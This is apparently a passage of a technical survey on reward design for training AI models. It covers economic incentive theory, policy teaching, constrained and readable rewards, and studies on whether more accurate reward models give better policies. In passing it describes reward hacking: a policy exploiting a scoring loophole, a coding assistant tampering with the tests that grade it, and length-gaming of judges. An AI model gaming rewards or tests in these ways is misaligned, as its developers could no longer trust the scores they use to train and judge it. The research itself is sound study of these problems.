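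Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor who is remodeling a home and enjoys the work up to a point. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and without those the job is worthless. The contractor can switch attention freely between the two. With any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor would attend only to speed, so a fixed payment is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This may explain why such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, but rare in home remodeling. The result is this extreme because of the assumptions about the job, and if the tasks competed less for attention, a small bonus might still help.

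For an assistant, the equivalent of a fixed wage is no further training of the starting policy. If a reward model measures only how confident an answer sounds, training on it may produce a worse assistant than the starting policy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe constraints as a substitute for incentives. For example, an office may ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Their model predicts more such restrictions where performance is harder to measure. A developer can similarly block a coding assistant's access to the tests that will grade its program, instead of finding the right penalty for tampering with them. A firm can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the first worker don't draw effort away from the other tasks.

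Fast-food chains provide some evidence that incentives depend on more than the value of the work. According to studies cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom, franchisees, who run their own restaurants under the chain's name, paid the chain at most 10% of sales, so they in effect earned a commission of at least 90%. Managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain usually received no explicit incentive based on profits or sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also benefits from the restaurant's long-term value and so needs a strong incentive not to neglect current sales, while a manager who doesn't share in that long-term value might neglect it if rewarded strongly for sales. Other explanations are possible, but inferring the value of a sale from either payment would clearly be a mistake.

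The best measure also depends on incentives that the designer didn't set. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that when an agent's performance affects its future pay through its reputation, a distorted measure can be better than an aligned one. Suppose that f = (1, 1), there is no noise, and reputation already gives the agent the full incentive for the second task. A measure that counts only the first task, with b = 1, leads to the ideal effort and a surplus of 1. An aligned measure, which counts both tasks equally, would add to the second task's incentive, which is already strong enough. Its best b is 0.5, which leads to an effort of (0.5, 1.5) and a surplus of only 0.75.

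### Paying a planner to change its policy

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) applies incentive design to agents that plan a sequence of actions. The agent has a reward R, and an interested party, such as a parent or a firm, has a different reward G. The party can add an incentive Δ(s) to each state, and the agent then follows the best policy for R + Δ. Each incentive must be between zero and a maximum for that state, and the expected discounted total must stay within a budget. Policy teaching means choosing incentives within these limits so that the agent's new policy is as good as possible under G.

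The best payment for a task often depends more on the agent's reluctance than on how much the payer values the task. Suppose parents have 10 to spend on three chores, which are worth 9, 6 and 6 to them. Their child dislikes the chores and will do them only for at least 6, 5 and 5 respectively. Paying 6 for the first chore leaves too little for another, so the parents get a value of 9. Paying 5 for each of the other two gets them 12. The best payments are therefore 0, 5 and 5, and the chore that the parents value most earns nothing. A chore that the child enjoys would also earn nothing, however much the parents valued it.

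This is a small case of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Zhang and Parkes use the knapsack problem to prove that policy teaching is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In their experiments, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took four to seven minutes. The task is easier if the party already knows exactly which policy it wants. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) formulates that case as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

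The party usually doesn't know the agent's reward. Watching the agent isn't enough to find it, because many rewards lead to the same behavior. If a child goes to the park instead of coming home, the parents learn that the child prefers the park, but not whether a snack would change that. Zhang and Parkes's method finds out by offering incentives:

1. Guess a reward that fits all the behavior observed so far and for which some affordable payment would improve the result.
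2. Offer that payment and observe the agent's new policy.
3. If the policy differs from the prediction, rule out the guess and other rewards close to it. If the result is the best so far, keep the payment.
4. Stop when no remaining guess allows a further improvement larger than a chosen tolerance.

They tested this on a simulated child walking home from school past a park. The parents' budget was usually enough to get the child to come home after visiting the park, but rarely enough to get the child to come straight home. The best version of the method averaged fewer than seven rounds at every problem size in that comparison. It chose guesses and incentives so that a failed prediction would rule out many other possible rewards.

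The final payments may not reflect all of the parents' preferences. The parents may want the child to skip the park but pay only for reaching home, because they can't afford to pay enough to keep the child away from the park. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* relates this research to work on reward poisoning, in which an attacker changes an agent's rewards to influence its policy. The two problems are mathematically similar, but the leader's aims are very different.

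### Taxes and several followers

Recent leader-follower research extends these problems to followers with different preferences. Thoma and colleagues applied their algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent, to a simulated economy in which the leader sets an income tax and a separate sales tax on each of three goods. Two equally large groups of households with different tastes for the goods learn how much to work and what to buy. The leader aims to maximize a measure of social welfare that combines household wealth, consumption and tax revenue.

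The method raised welfare by about 25%. It set a low tax on the good that households liked most on average and a higher tax on the one they liked least. The welfare formula treats all three goods alike, so the difference in taxes came from how households respond, not from the leader valuing one good more than another. Thoma and colleagues also tried a simpler method that changes the taxes slightly and compares the results. It took longer and didn't distinguish between the goods this way, but reached about the same welfare. Very different incentives can therefore produce similar results, which makes the leader's values even harder to infer from the incentives.

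Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider one leader and several followers. Each follower plans for itself and doesn't affect the others' situations, but the leader's result depends on what they all do together. The leader can pay each follower a different amount for the same action in the same state, and these payments count against the leader's objective. For example, a ride-sharing company might offer passengers different discounts to encourage early bookings.

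A follower may have several equally good responses, and the leader may care which one it chooses. Wei and colleagues assume that followers break such ties in the leader's favor. Their algorithm searches for payments and policies together, requiring each follower's policy to earn as much as its best response. This avoids inverting a Hessian. They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, but which may not be the best solution overall. In a small grid world with random movement, the algorithm met the constraint and improved the leader's result.

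It is optimistic to assume that ties go the leader's way, because nothing makes a follower take the route the leader prefers when two routes are equally good for the follower. Zhang and Parkes are more cautious and require the desired action to be better for the agent by at least a small margin. In KL-penalized training, if two answers receive the same score, the best policy keeps them in the same proportion as in the starting policy, whichever one the designer prefers.

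### Where the comparison with pay fails

Parts of the economic model carry over to training almost exactly, with the KL penalty in place of the agent's cost of effort. Suppose that accuracy and clarity vary independently among the starting policy's answers, each with a normal distribution and a variance of 1. The designer values them equally, but the training reward is b · (2 · accuracy + clarity). With β = 1, the best policy under the KL penalty raises average accuracy and clarity by bg, where g = (2, 1), and its KL divergence from the starting policy is |bg|²/2. If the designer also subtracts the penalty from the value of the answers, the best b is again 0.6.

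But an employer must pay employees for their effort, whereas a designer may not care about the divergence for its own sake. If the designer doesn't, a larger b is always better in this model, as in the earlier three-answer example.

The designer also pays no more to give a score of 100 in training than a score of 1, so nothing corresponds directly to the parents' budget or to the cost of discounts for passengers. A designer can add a penalty for large scores, but must then decide how large to make it. There is no risk premium either, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score. Independent noise that averages to zero doesn't change the best policy, though it may make training slower and less reliable. The case with ρσ² = 2 is about risk-averse employees, so it doesn't justify halving an assistant's rewards.

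An assistant's starting policy has a similar effect to the agent's own reward R, even though an assistant doesn't have a separate wage and private preferences as an employee does. The KL-penalized training objective is equivalent to adding β · log π₀(y | x) to the training reward and giving the policy a bonus for randomness. In the example with wrong, passable and excellent answers, the starting policy gives the passable answer four times as often as the excellent one. With β = 1, the excellent answer must score about 1.39 higher than the passable one to become equally likely. For a given β, that gap depends only on the starting policy, not on how much better the excellent answer is.

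Employees and policies differ most in how they respond to incentives. An employee can read a bonus plan, notice a loophole and use it the same day, or quit. A policy in training changes through updates based on the responses it samples. It may miss a loophole for a long time because it never samples a response that uses it, then exploit the loophole heavily once it does. A policy also keeps what it has learned until further training changes it, whereas an employee may drop a habit as soon as the bonus for it ends.

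These differences limit what the theory can predict about a real training run. The worked model and policy teaching both assume that the follower finds its best response to the incentive. Zhang and Parkes left agents that are still learning to future research, and asked whether reward shaping could be adapted to agents whose own rewards are unknown.

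## The case for training on results while keeping the reward readable

A designer can use results to choose a reward and still limit how far that reward departs from the stated objective. On this middle position, the best reward for a particular learner may differ from what the designer values, but people should be able to check the reward, and some departures are unacceptable however well the policy performs. The designer can limit the size of the change, which policies it can make optimal, the form of the reward, or the part of the reward that training on results can alter.

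### Penalizing distance from the original reward

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* considers a designer who already has a reward u but wants the agent to avoid certain actions in certain situations, such as moves along the edge of a cliff. The designer looks for a new reward r that minimizes

‖r − u‖ − λ · ρ_u(π)

The distance ‖r − u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the scores. The agent adopts the policy π under r, ρ_u(π) is that policy's average discounted score per step under u, and λ sets the weight of performance relative to distance. Any policy within ε of the best score under r must avoid the forbidden actions.

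When actions don't affect later situations, the paper gives an exact solution. Suppose the assistant can give a breezy answer worth 1.0 under u, give a careful one worth 0.6, or refuse, which is worth 0.1. The designer forbids the breezy answer because it leaves out a safety warning. With ε = 0.1, the closest suitable reward gives the breezy answer 0.75 and the careful one 0.85, and leaves the refusal at 0.1. Its distance from u is about 0.35, compared with 0.5 if only the breezy answer's reward were lowered. The new gap between the careful and breezy answers equals ε, so it would be 0.1 whether the missing warning was trivial or vital. Even this minimal change therefore produces a score that doesn't show how bad the forbidden answer is.

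Limiting the distance between r and u also limits the loss in performance. If no score changes by more than D, the best policy under r falls short of the best policy under u by at most 2D per step, because the change can make the better policy look at most D worse and the other at most D better. In the example, D is 0.25 and the loss is 0.4.

But a small distance doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.51, moving each score slightly more than 0.005 toward the other reverses their order, and a policy that always gives the higher-scored answer switches to the other one. The loss under u is only 0.01, which is reassuring if u includes everything that matters. If u is a reward model that leaves out an important difference between the two answers, the switch could do serious harm. Conversely, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question produces a large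 distance but no change in behavior.

The penalty can also make the designer settle for worse behavior. One of the paper's small test worlds has goals worth 50, 10 and 5 points, and the designer forbids the action that leads to the 50-point goal. The search algorithm steered the agent to the 5-point goal because the 10-point goal would have required a larger change to the reward. This solution scored 3.82 on the combined measure of distance and performance, where lower is better, compared with 14.96 for making the agent follow the best permitted policy.

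The algorithm only searches locally because finding the smallest suitable change, or even one guaranteed to be close to it, is NP-hard in general. The problem is hard because the number of permitted policies can grow exponentially with the number of situations.

### Protecting the best policy

An invariance constraint allows changes of any size as long as they preserve the behavior that the designer wants. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, starts from a target policy that is optimal under u and requires, for every situation s and action a, that

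A_r(s, a) ≤ A_u(s, a)

Each advantage compares action a with the target policy's choice, assuming the agent follows the target policy afterward. Under u, no action has an advantage above zero, and every inferior action has a negative one. The new reward r may lower an inferior action's advantage but never raise it. The target policy therefore stays optimal, and every policy optimal under r is also optimal under u.

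This condition lets the designer rule out one of two equally good actions, whereas potential-based shaping preserves all the optimal policies. The condition also permits some useful changes that the shaping theorem doesn't cover, such as widening the lead of careful answers over breezy ones from 0.4 to 4.

The guarantee applies only to optimal policies, which real learners usually don't reach. In the earlier example, wrong, passable and excellent answers are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Training scores of 0, −1 and 1 satisfy the constraint, because both inferior answers are at least as far below the excellent one as they are in true value, but these scores rank the wrong answer above the passable one. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the wrong answer 54% of the time, compared with 35% after training on the true values, and the expected value of u is 0.376 instead of 0.420.

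A stricter condition that no change may narrow the gap between a better answer and a worse one would prevent this. Any change that meets it moves probability toward better answers, so for a single prompt, the best policy under the KL penalty does at least as well on u as it would after training on u itself. This guarantee doesn't cover a network whose training stops before it reaches that policy. Devidze also notes that invariance might not hold when a neural network represents the situations, although the designed rewards still sped up learning in that test.

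Either condition requires the designer to know a lot in advance. That is realistic for one use Devidze has in mind, training simulators and educational games, where the teacher knows the solution and the learner doesn't. But nobody has an optimal policy for an assistant. A developer could use a stronger model's answers as the target, although the constraint would then preserve that model's mistakes too.

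### Limiting the reward's form

A reward can satisfy these conditions and still consist of thousands of numbers that nobody will read. Structural constraints keep it simple. A sparse reward has nonzero scores in only a few situations. A feature-based reward has the form

r(s, a) = φ₁f₁(s, a) + φ₂f₂(s, a) + …

Each feature f is 1 if a simple description fits and 0 if it doesn't, and φ is the feature's score. If the descriptions form a tree, with branches such as "has the key" and "is at the goal", a person can follow the branches to see where a score comes from. This design guarantees only that there are few numbers to check, so the numbers could still be wrong.

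Because sparse rewards tend to slow learning, Devidze searches for the most informative reward among those that are sparse enough and satisfy an invariance constraint. A reward is informative in this sense if even a short-sighted agent can tell good actions from bad ones. Let δ(s, a) be the full gap under u between the best action and an inferior action a, and let δ_h(s, a) be the gap under r for an agent that looks only h steps ahead. Informativeness is

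I(r) = −Σ max(0, δ(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

The sum runs over situations, inferior actions and several horizons h. Its maximum is 0, which it reaches when the agent sees at least the full gap at all of these horizons.

The main test used a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal in one corner. The table shows how many episodes an agent needed to reach 75% and 95% of the total expected reward, averaged over 40 runs. All performance is measured by the original reward.

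| Training reward | Cells with nonzero scores | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Five extra cells, chosen and scored by hand | 6 | never | never |
| The same five cells, optimized scores | 6 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Five extra cells, optimized choice and scores | 6 | 280 | 822 |
| All cells, optimized scores | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| Potential-based shaping from the solved task | 49 | 5 | 15 |

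A reward can be easy to read and look sensible but still be bad. At each of the five cells, such as the doorways between rooms, the handmade reward gave 1 point for the best move and took away 1 for any other. It was the only reward in the table with which the agent never learned the task. The agent did learn when the same five cells were given scores that satisfied the invariance constraint. Letting the algorithm choose the cells as well cut the time needed to reach 95% by a factor of about 17.

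Keeping the reward readable also slowed learning. The agent needed about nine times as many episodes with six scored cells as with optimized scores in every cell. Potential-based shaping was faster than both, but it used the exact value of every cell, which the designer can calculate only after solving the task.

People can still misread a reward that is both readable and effective. In another test, the agent had to pick up a key before going to the goal, and the optimized sparse reward gave a high score for picking up the key. A reader could mistake that score for a preference, as with the half-open boxes in the earlier experiment. But because the score is visible, the reader can also ask what it is for and test whether the agent still goes to the goal. The same bonus would be much harder to notice if it were spread over thousands of parameters.

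### A reward that adapts to the learner

The most useful reward may change as the learner improves. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, define informativeness as how well the learner would perform after one update with a given reward. Measuring this directly would require an update for every candidate, so they use the meta-gradient of a simple learning algorithm to derive an approximation:

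I(r) = Σ d_T(s) · d_L(s) · π_L(a | s)² · [A_u(s, a) − Ā_u(s)] · [r(s, a) − r̄(s)]

The sum runs over all situations and actions. The terms d_T(s) and d_L(s) are how often the target policy and the learner reach situation s, and π_L(a | s) is how often the learner takes action a there. The first bracket is how much better the action is than the learner's average choice, and the second is how much higher it scores than that average. A reward is therefore informative if it gives high scores to better-than-average actions, especially ones the learner often takes in situations the target policy often reaches.

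Training repeats two steps. The teacher observes the learner's policy and chooses the most informative reward that satisfies the invariance and structural constraints, and then the learner trains on that reward. In the experiments, the teacher updated the reward every five episodes and the learner updated its policy every two.

Devidze and colleagues tested this in similar room and key worlds. The room reward had 40 scores, one for each action in each of ten regions, and the key reward used a small tree. They compared the adaptive reward with the original reward, one chosen only to satisfy the constraints, and one chosen by the earlier, fixed measure of informativeness. Learners improved fastest with the adaptive reward in both worlds. In the room world, its advantage was larger for a group of learners that began with different bad habits, such as often choosing the wrong move at doorways.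 Both worlds were very small, and the teacher knew an optimal policy for each. They also warn that changing the reward could make learning unstable.

A proof in the paper shows how such a reward can teach well without expressing a stable preference. The learner always gives the answer with the highest immediate score and chooses at random between ties. The teacher can give each answer any score from −1 to 1, with no invariance constraint. The proof considers the slowest case, in which only one of the answers still in use is below the learner's average in each round. For example:

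| True value of the answer | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The learner starts by giving all four answers equally often, with an average value of 0.65, so the teacher penalizes only the worthless one. Once the learner stops giving that answer, the average rises to 0.87 and the teacher also penalizes the answer worth 0.7. After round 3 the learner always gives the best answer. By the theorem, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of actions.

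The designer's values stay the same, but the answer worth 0.9 first gets the same score as the best answer and later the same score as the worthless one. Among the answers still in use, a score of 1 marks those better than the learner's current average. People can therefore interpret the scores if they know what the learner was doing at the time, but not from the reward alone.

An invariance constraint would have ruled out the first two rewards, because they give the answers worth 1.0 and 0.9 the same score. It would have allowed the third, which gives three answers of very different value the same score of −1. The constraint preserves which answer is best, but not the differences among the others.

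A teacher who follows informativeness alone also has no reason to keep penalizing answers the learner has dropped, because their scores no longer affect informativeness. The proof keeps the penalty on the worthless answer, but if a teacher reset that answer's score to 1, the learner would start giving it again.

Updating the reward less often would at least make its history easier to check. Devidze and colleagues found that updating it every 100 or 1,000 episodes instead of every five reduced the variation between runs without affecting overall performance. Over 200,000 episodes, an auditor would have 200 versions to examine if the reward were updated every 1,000 episodes, instead of 40,000 if it were updated every five.

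### Keeping the preference record separate

The designer can avoid making one function serve both purposes by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = p(x, y) + f(x, y)

The developer fits the preference record p to labels so that it predicts human judgments, then freezes it. Training on results can change only the shaping term f, which is added to p. Zheng and colleagues' method has the same form, with the task reward in place of p. In the example of the careful and breezy answers, p would keep the gap of 0.4 that matches the judges' 60–40 split, and f would add the 3.6 needed to make this policy careful. The developer can still test p against new labels, and f is exactly what training on results has added. If the developer later changes the model or β, they can discard f and start again from p.

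The split alone doesn't guarantee anything about behavior, because a large enough f can reverse any preference in p. The condition that no gap may narrow prevents such reversals and still lets f widen gaps as much as necessary. It works better here than keeping f between −c and c, which only protects gaps larger than 2c. Adding 3.6 to a gap would require c to be at least 1.8, and f could then reverse gaps of almost 3.6 elsewhere.

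That condition also preserves the mistakes in p. If judges preferred confident errors when they labeled the data, f can't correct this, even if later evaluations reveal the problem. A defender of the split would say the developer should then collect new labels and refit p rather than hide the correction in f. This keeps the correction visible but loses some of the speed of training on results. An f with millions of parameters would be hard to interpret, so a designer may also want to give it a simple structure.

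For language models, the closest equivalent of a readable reward is a rubric. Methods such as *RARE*, which replaces criteria that no longer separate the policy's responses, have a weakness similar to that of the adaptive rewards. For example, a rubric for medical answers might include a criterion for stating the maximum dose. Once every response states it, the method may replace that criterion. Someone who reads the new rubric could conclude that doses no longer matter, and if the assistant began to leave them out, no criterion would penalize it. A developer could instead keep everything people want in a fixed list, use results only to choose which criteria the policy currently trains on, and keep testing the policy on the whole list.

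The wording of a criterion can be misleading. A judge model might score "explains the reasoning clearly" mainly by length, so the policy would learn to write longer answers while the rubric still looked sensible. But because the criterion is scored separately, a developer can ask people to rate the clarity of a sample of answers and compare their ratings with the judge's scores. If the two disagree, the developer can correct that criterion without changing the rest of the rubric.

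## Whether more accurate reward models produce better policies

Developers commonly choose reward models by their accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the reward model's scores are.

### Reward variance

If all the policy's likely responses score nearly the same, training barely changes it, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. Reward variance measures how well the scores separate the responses to a prompt x:

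Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

Here y is a response from the current policy, and r̄(x) is the policy's average score on prompt x. The variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled responses. If the assistant gives careful and breezy answers equally often, a gap of 0.4 between their scores means a variance of 0.04, and a gap of 4 means a variance of 4.

Razin and colleagues prove three theorems about the time t that training needs to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount. They assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

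**Low variance makes training slow at any accuracy.** If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts under the starting policy, then

t ≥ K · V^(−1/3)

K depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. If the variance V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. The proof shows that low variance shrinks both the slope of the training objective and its higher derivatives, so the policy can't quickly reach a steeper region.

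**A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than one that is almost entirely inaccurate.** For any starting policy and N possible responses, Razin and colleagues construct two rewards. The first, r, has accuracy 1 because it ranks all the responses correctly, but it squeezes their scores into such a small range that t can be made arbitrarily long. The second, r′, gives the top score to some good response y\* and ranks the other responses in the wrong order, with scores far below it. Its accuracy is at most 2/N, but t is at most a constant divided by π₀(y\*), the starting probability of y\*. With 1,000 possible responses, r′ ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly and can still quickly lead the policy to a good answer.

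**The best reward model depends on the starting policy.** There are two rewards, r and r′, and two groups of equally good starting policies, such that training with r takes a bounded time for the first group and arbitrarily long for the second, while the reverse is true for r′. In the proof, each reward gives a high score to only one good answer, and that answer is different for r and r′. Policies in the first group sometimes give the answer that r scores highly but almost never the one that r′ does, so they can learn only from r. For the same reason, the second group can learn only from r′.

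The last two theorems also assume that every possible response has its own adjustable parameter. In a real network, a change that makes one response more likely affects many others.

### The main experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgments. They trained reward models on 80% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with ranked responses, and used the rest to train policies. They trained the policies with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

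One experiment used five reward models, each trained on a different mixture of preference pairs from the starting policy and UltraFeedback's own pairs, which came from other models. A sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but had low variance. It used ArmoRM's scores, multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. All the rewards were on a common scale.

| Training reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
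|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low reward variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.940.

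These correlations come from only six reward models. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so they can't show which property mattered. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy comes largely from the artificial sixth model, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from on half of the prompts. GRPO rescales each group's scores, which would undo most of that handicap.

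In variations of the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was 0.05 to 0.42 for on-policy accuracy and 0.29 to 0.89 for the combined measure, so variance was not clearly a better predictor than accuracy. Variance was much better at predicting how fast the training reward would rise, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all the experiments. High variance makes the policy change quickly, but the policy improves only if the reward model favors outputs that are actually better.

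Accuracy matters more as training continues. With less accurate reward models, the true reward levels off sooner and may eventually fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate models also usually reach the same true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy. A developer who can train only briefly might therefore prefer a less accurate reward model with high variance, while one who limits the KL divergence might prefer the more accurate one.

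Best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the policy, has no such trade-off. The assistant writes N responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one, which always picks the best of the N responses.

### Different policies, different reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies on four public reward models. The table shows each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, and the gain in true reward after two epochs for three starting policies.

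| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain for Pythia-1B | Gain for Llama-3.2-1B | Gain for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model did best for each policy, though the lead for Pythia-1B is within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies, and its own score rose the most. With Llama-3.2-1B, its score rose by 0.898 but the true reward rose by only 0.274. It was also the least accurate of the four on every policy's responses, so high variance without accuracy didn't help.

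The result for RM-Tulu-V2-8B partly reflects a problem with the benchmark. The model ranks third on RewardBench, but it was the most accurate of the four on UltraFeedback's own response pairs, at 86.0%. A developer who had measured accuracy on the training prompts would have rated it higher.

### The 2024 studies

Two earlier studies had questioned whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible gain in true reward was lost by optimizing the substitute.

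A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench predicted the results moderately well. The rank correlation was 0.753 for best-of-N sampling and 0.610 for PPO, a common algorithm for training policies. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. For mathematics prompts, the correlation was 0.610 for best-of-N and only 0.145 for PPO, possibly because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers others.

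Wen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy predicts policy quality better when it is measured on-policy, using responses from the model that they were going to train. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.610 to 0.648, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.753 to 0.644, so on-policy pairs do not reliably help. The setting was artificial because the reward models differed only in their flipped labels, whereas real ones also differ in size, data and starting model. PPO also ran without a KL penalty, which makes a reward model's errors easier to exploit.

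Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported the stronger result that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 models of three sizes to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and found this pattern on all three tasks. The reward models came from different stages of training, and their accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness.

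This is weak evidence that extra accuracy does harm. The reward models used to score the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models being tested, so a policy could look worse because it was scored incorrectly. Accuracy also varied with the length of reward-model training, so overfitting might explain the result. Score variance did not explain it consistently. The most successful reward model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

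### Do benchmarks predict trained policies?

The most direct test of a benchmark is to train policies on many reward models and compare the results. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this for *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts. Most have one correct and three incorrect responses, so random guessing scores 25% on those.

The benchmark's scores predicted reward models' performance well in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on these tests was 0.87.

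They then used 17 reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model line | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the same line, with flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the same line, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
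| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A reward model with very low accuracy, scoring 6.1, made the policy much worse than it had been. Among the nine models in the first row, increases in accuracy above a score of about 50 made almost no difference to the policy. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was the best at choosing among finished responses but raised the policy's average by just 0.4 points.

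Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last row mainly to the reward models' origin. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap, and other accuracy benchmarks showed a similar pattern. They recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly. It is unclear why a shared origin matters so much. It could affect how well the reward model separates the policy's typical responses, but the PPO results alone don't show this.

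*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training with larger reward models produced better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. A higher RewardBench score did not necessarily improve results, and mattered less than how susceptible the reward model was to reward hacking. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the policy toward longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

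Larger reward models don't reliably produce better policies either. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 42.3 on Arena-Hard. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model lowered its score to 38.8, while training with the paper's own 1.8-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 52.6. Whether a reward model helped also depended on the benchmark, since on AlpacaEval the policy improved with all seven reward models, including the largest.

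### Judges that reason before they choose

Many newer reward models are language models that state in words which of two responses is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds for creative writing. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before choosing a story, while "Answer-Only" judges name only the better one. A larger Answer-Only judge, with 32 billion parameters, served as the reference for both and agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79% of story pairs it had not seen.

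The Thinking judges agreed with the reference more often than the Answer-Only judges at every size, but the Answer-Only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 961 rating points with the Answer-Only judge and 803 with the Thinking judge. The Thinking judge's policy then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained on an unmodified Thinking judge had reached 542, although that judge was only 60.0% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the trained judge.

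This study used online DPO, which uses only which of two fresh responses the judge prefers, not by how much. Low reward variance in Razin and colleagues' sense therefore can't explain the reversal. The judges may have made errors on different kinds of responses, or one judge may have become less accurate sooner as the policy changed. Raychev and colleagues did not measure agreement on individual responses during training, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

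The comparison may also be biased, because the reference judge uses the same format and training method as the Answer-Only judges and may share some of their errors. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive. A safer finding comes from comparing judges of the same kind. Some Thinking judges from the middle of their training produced better policies than later, more accurate versions. Larger judges also generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

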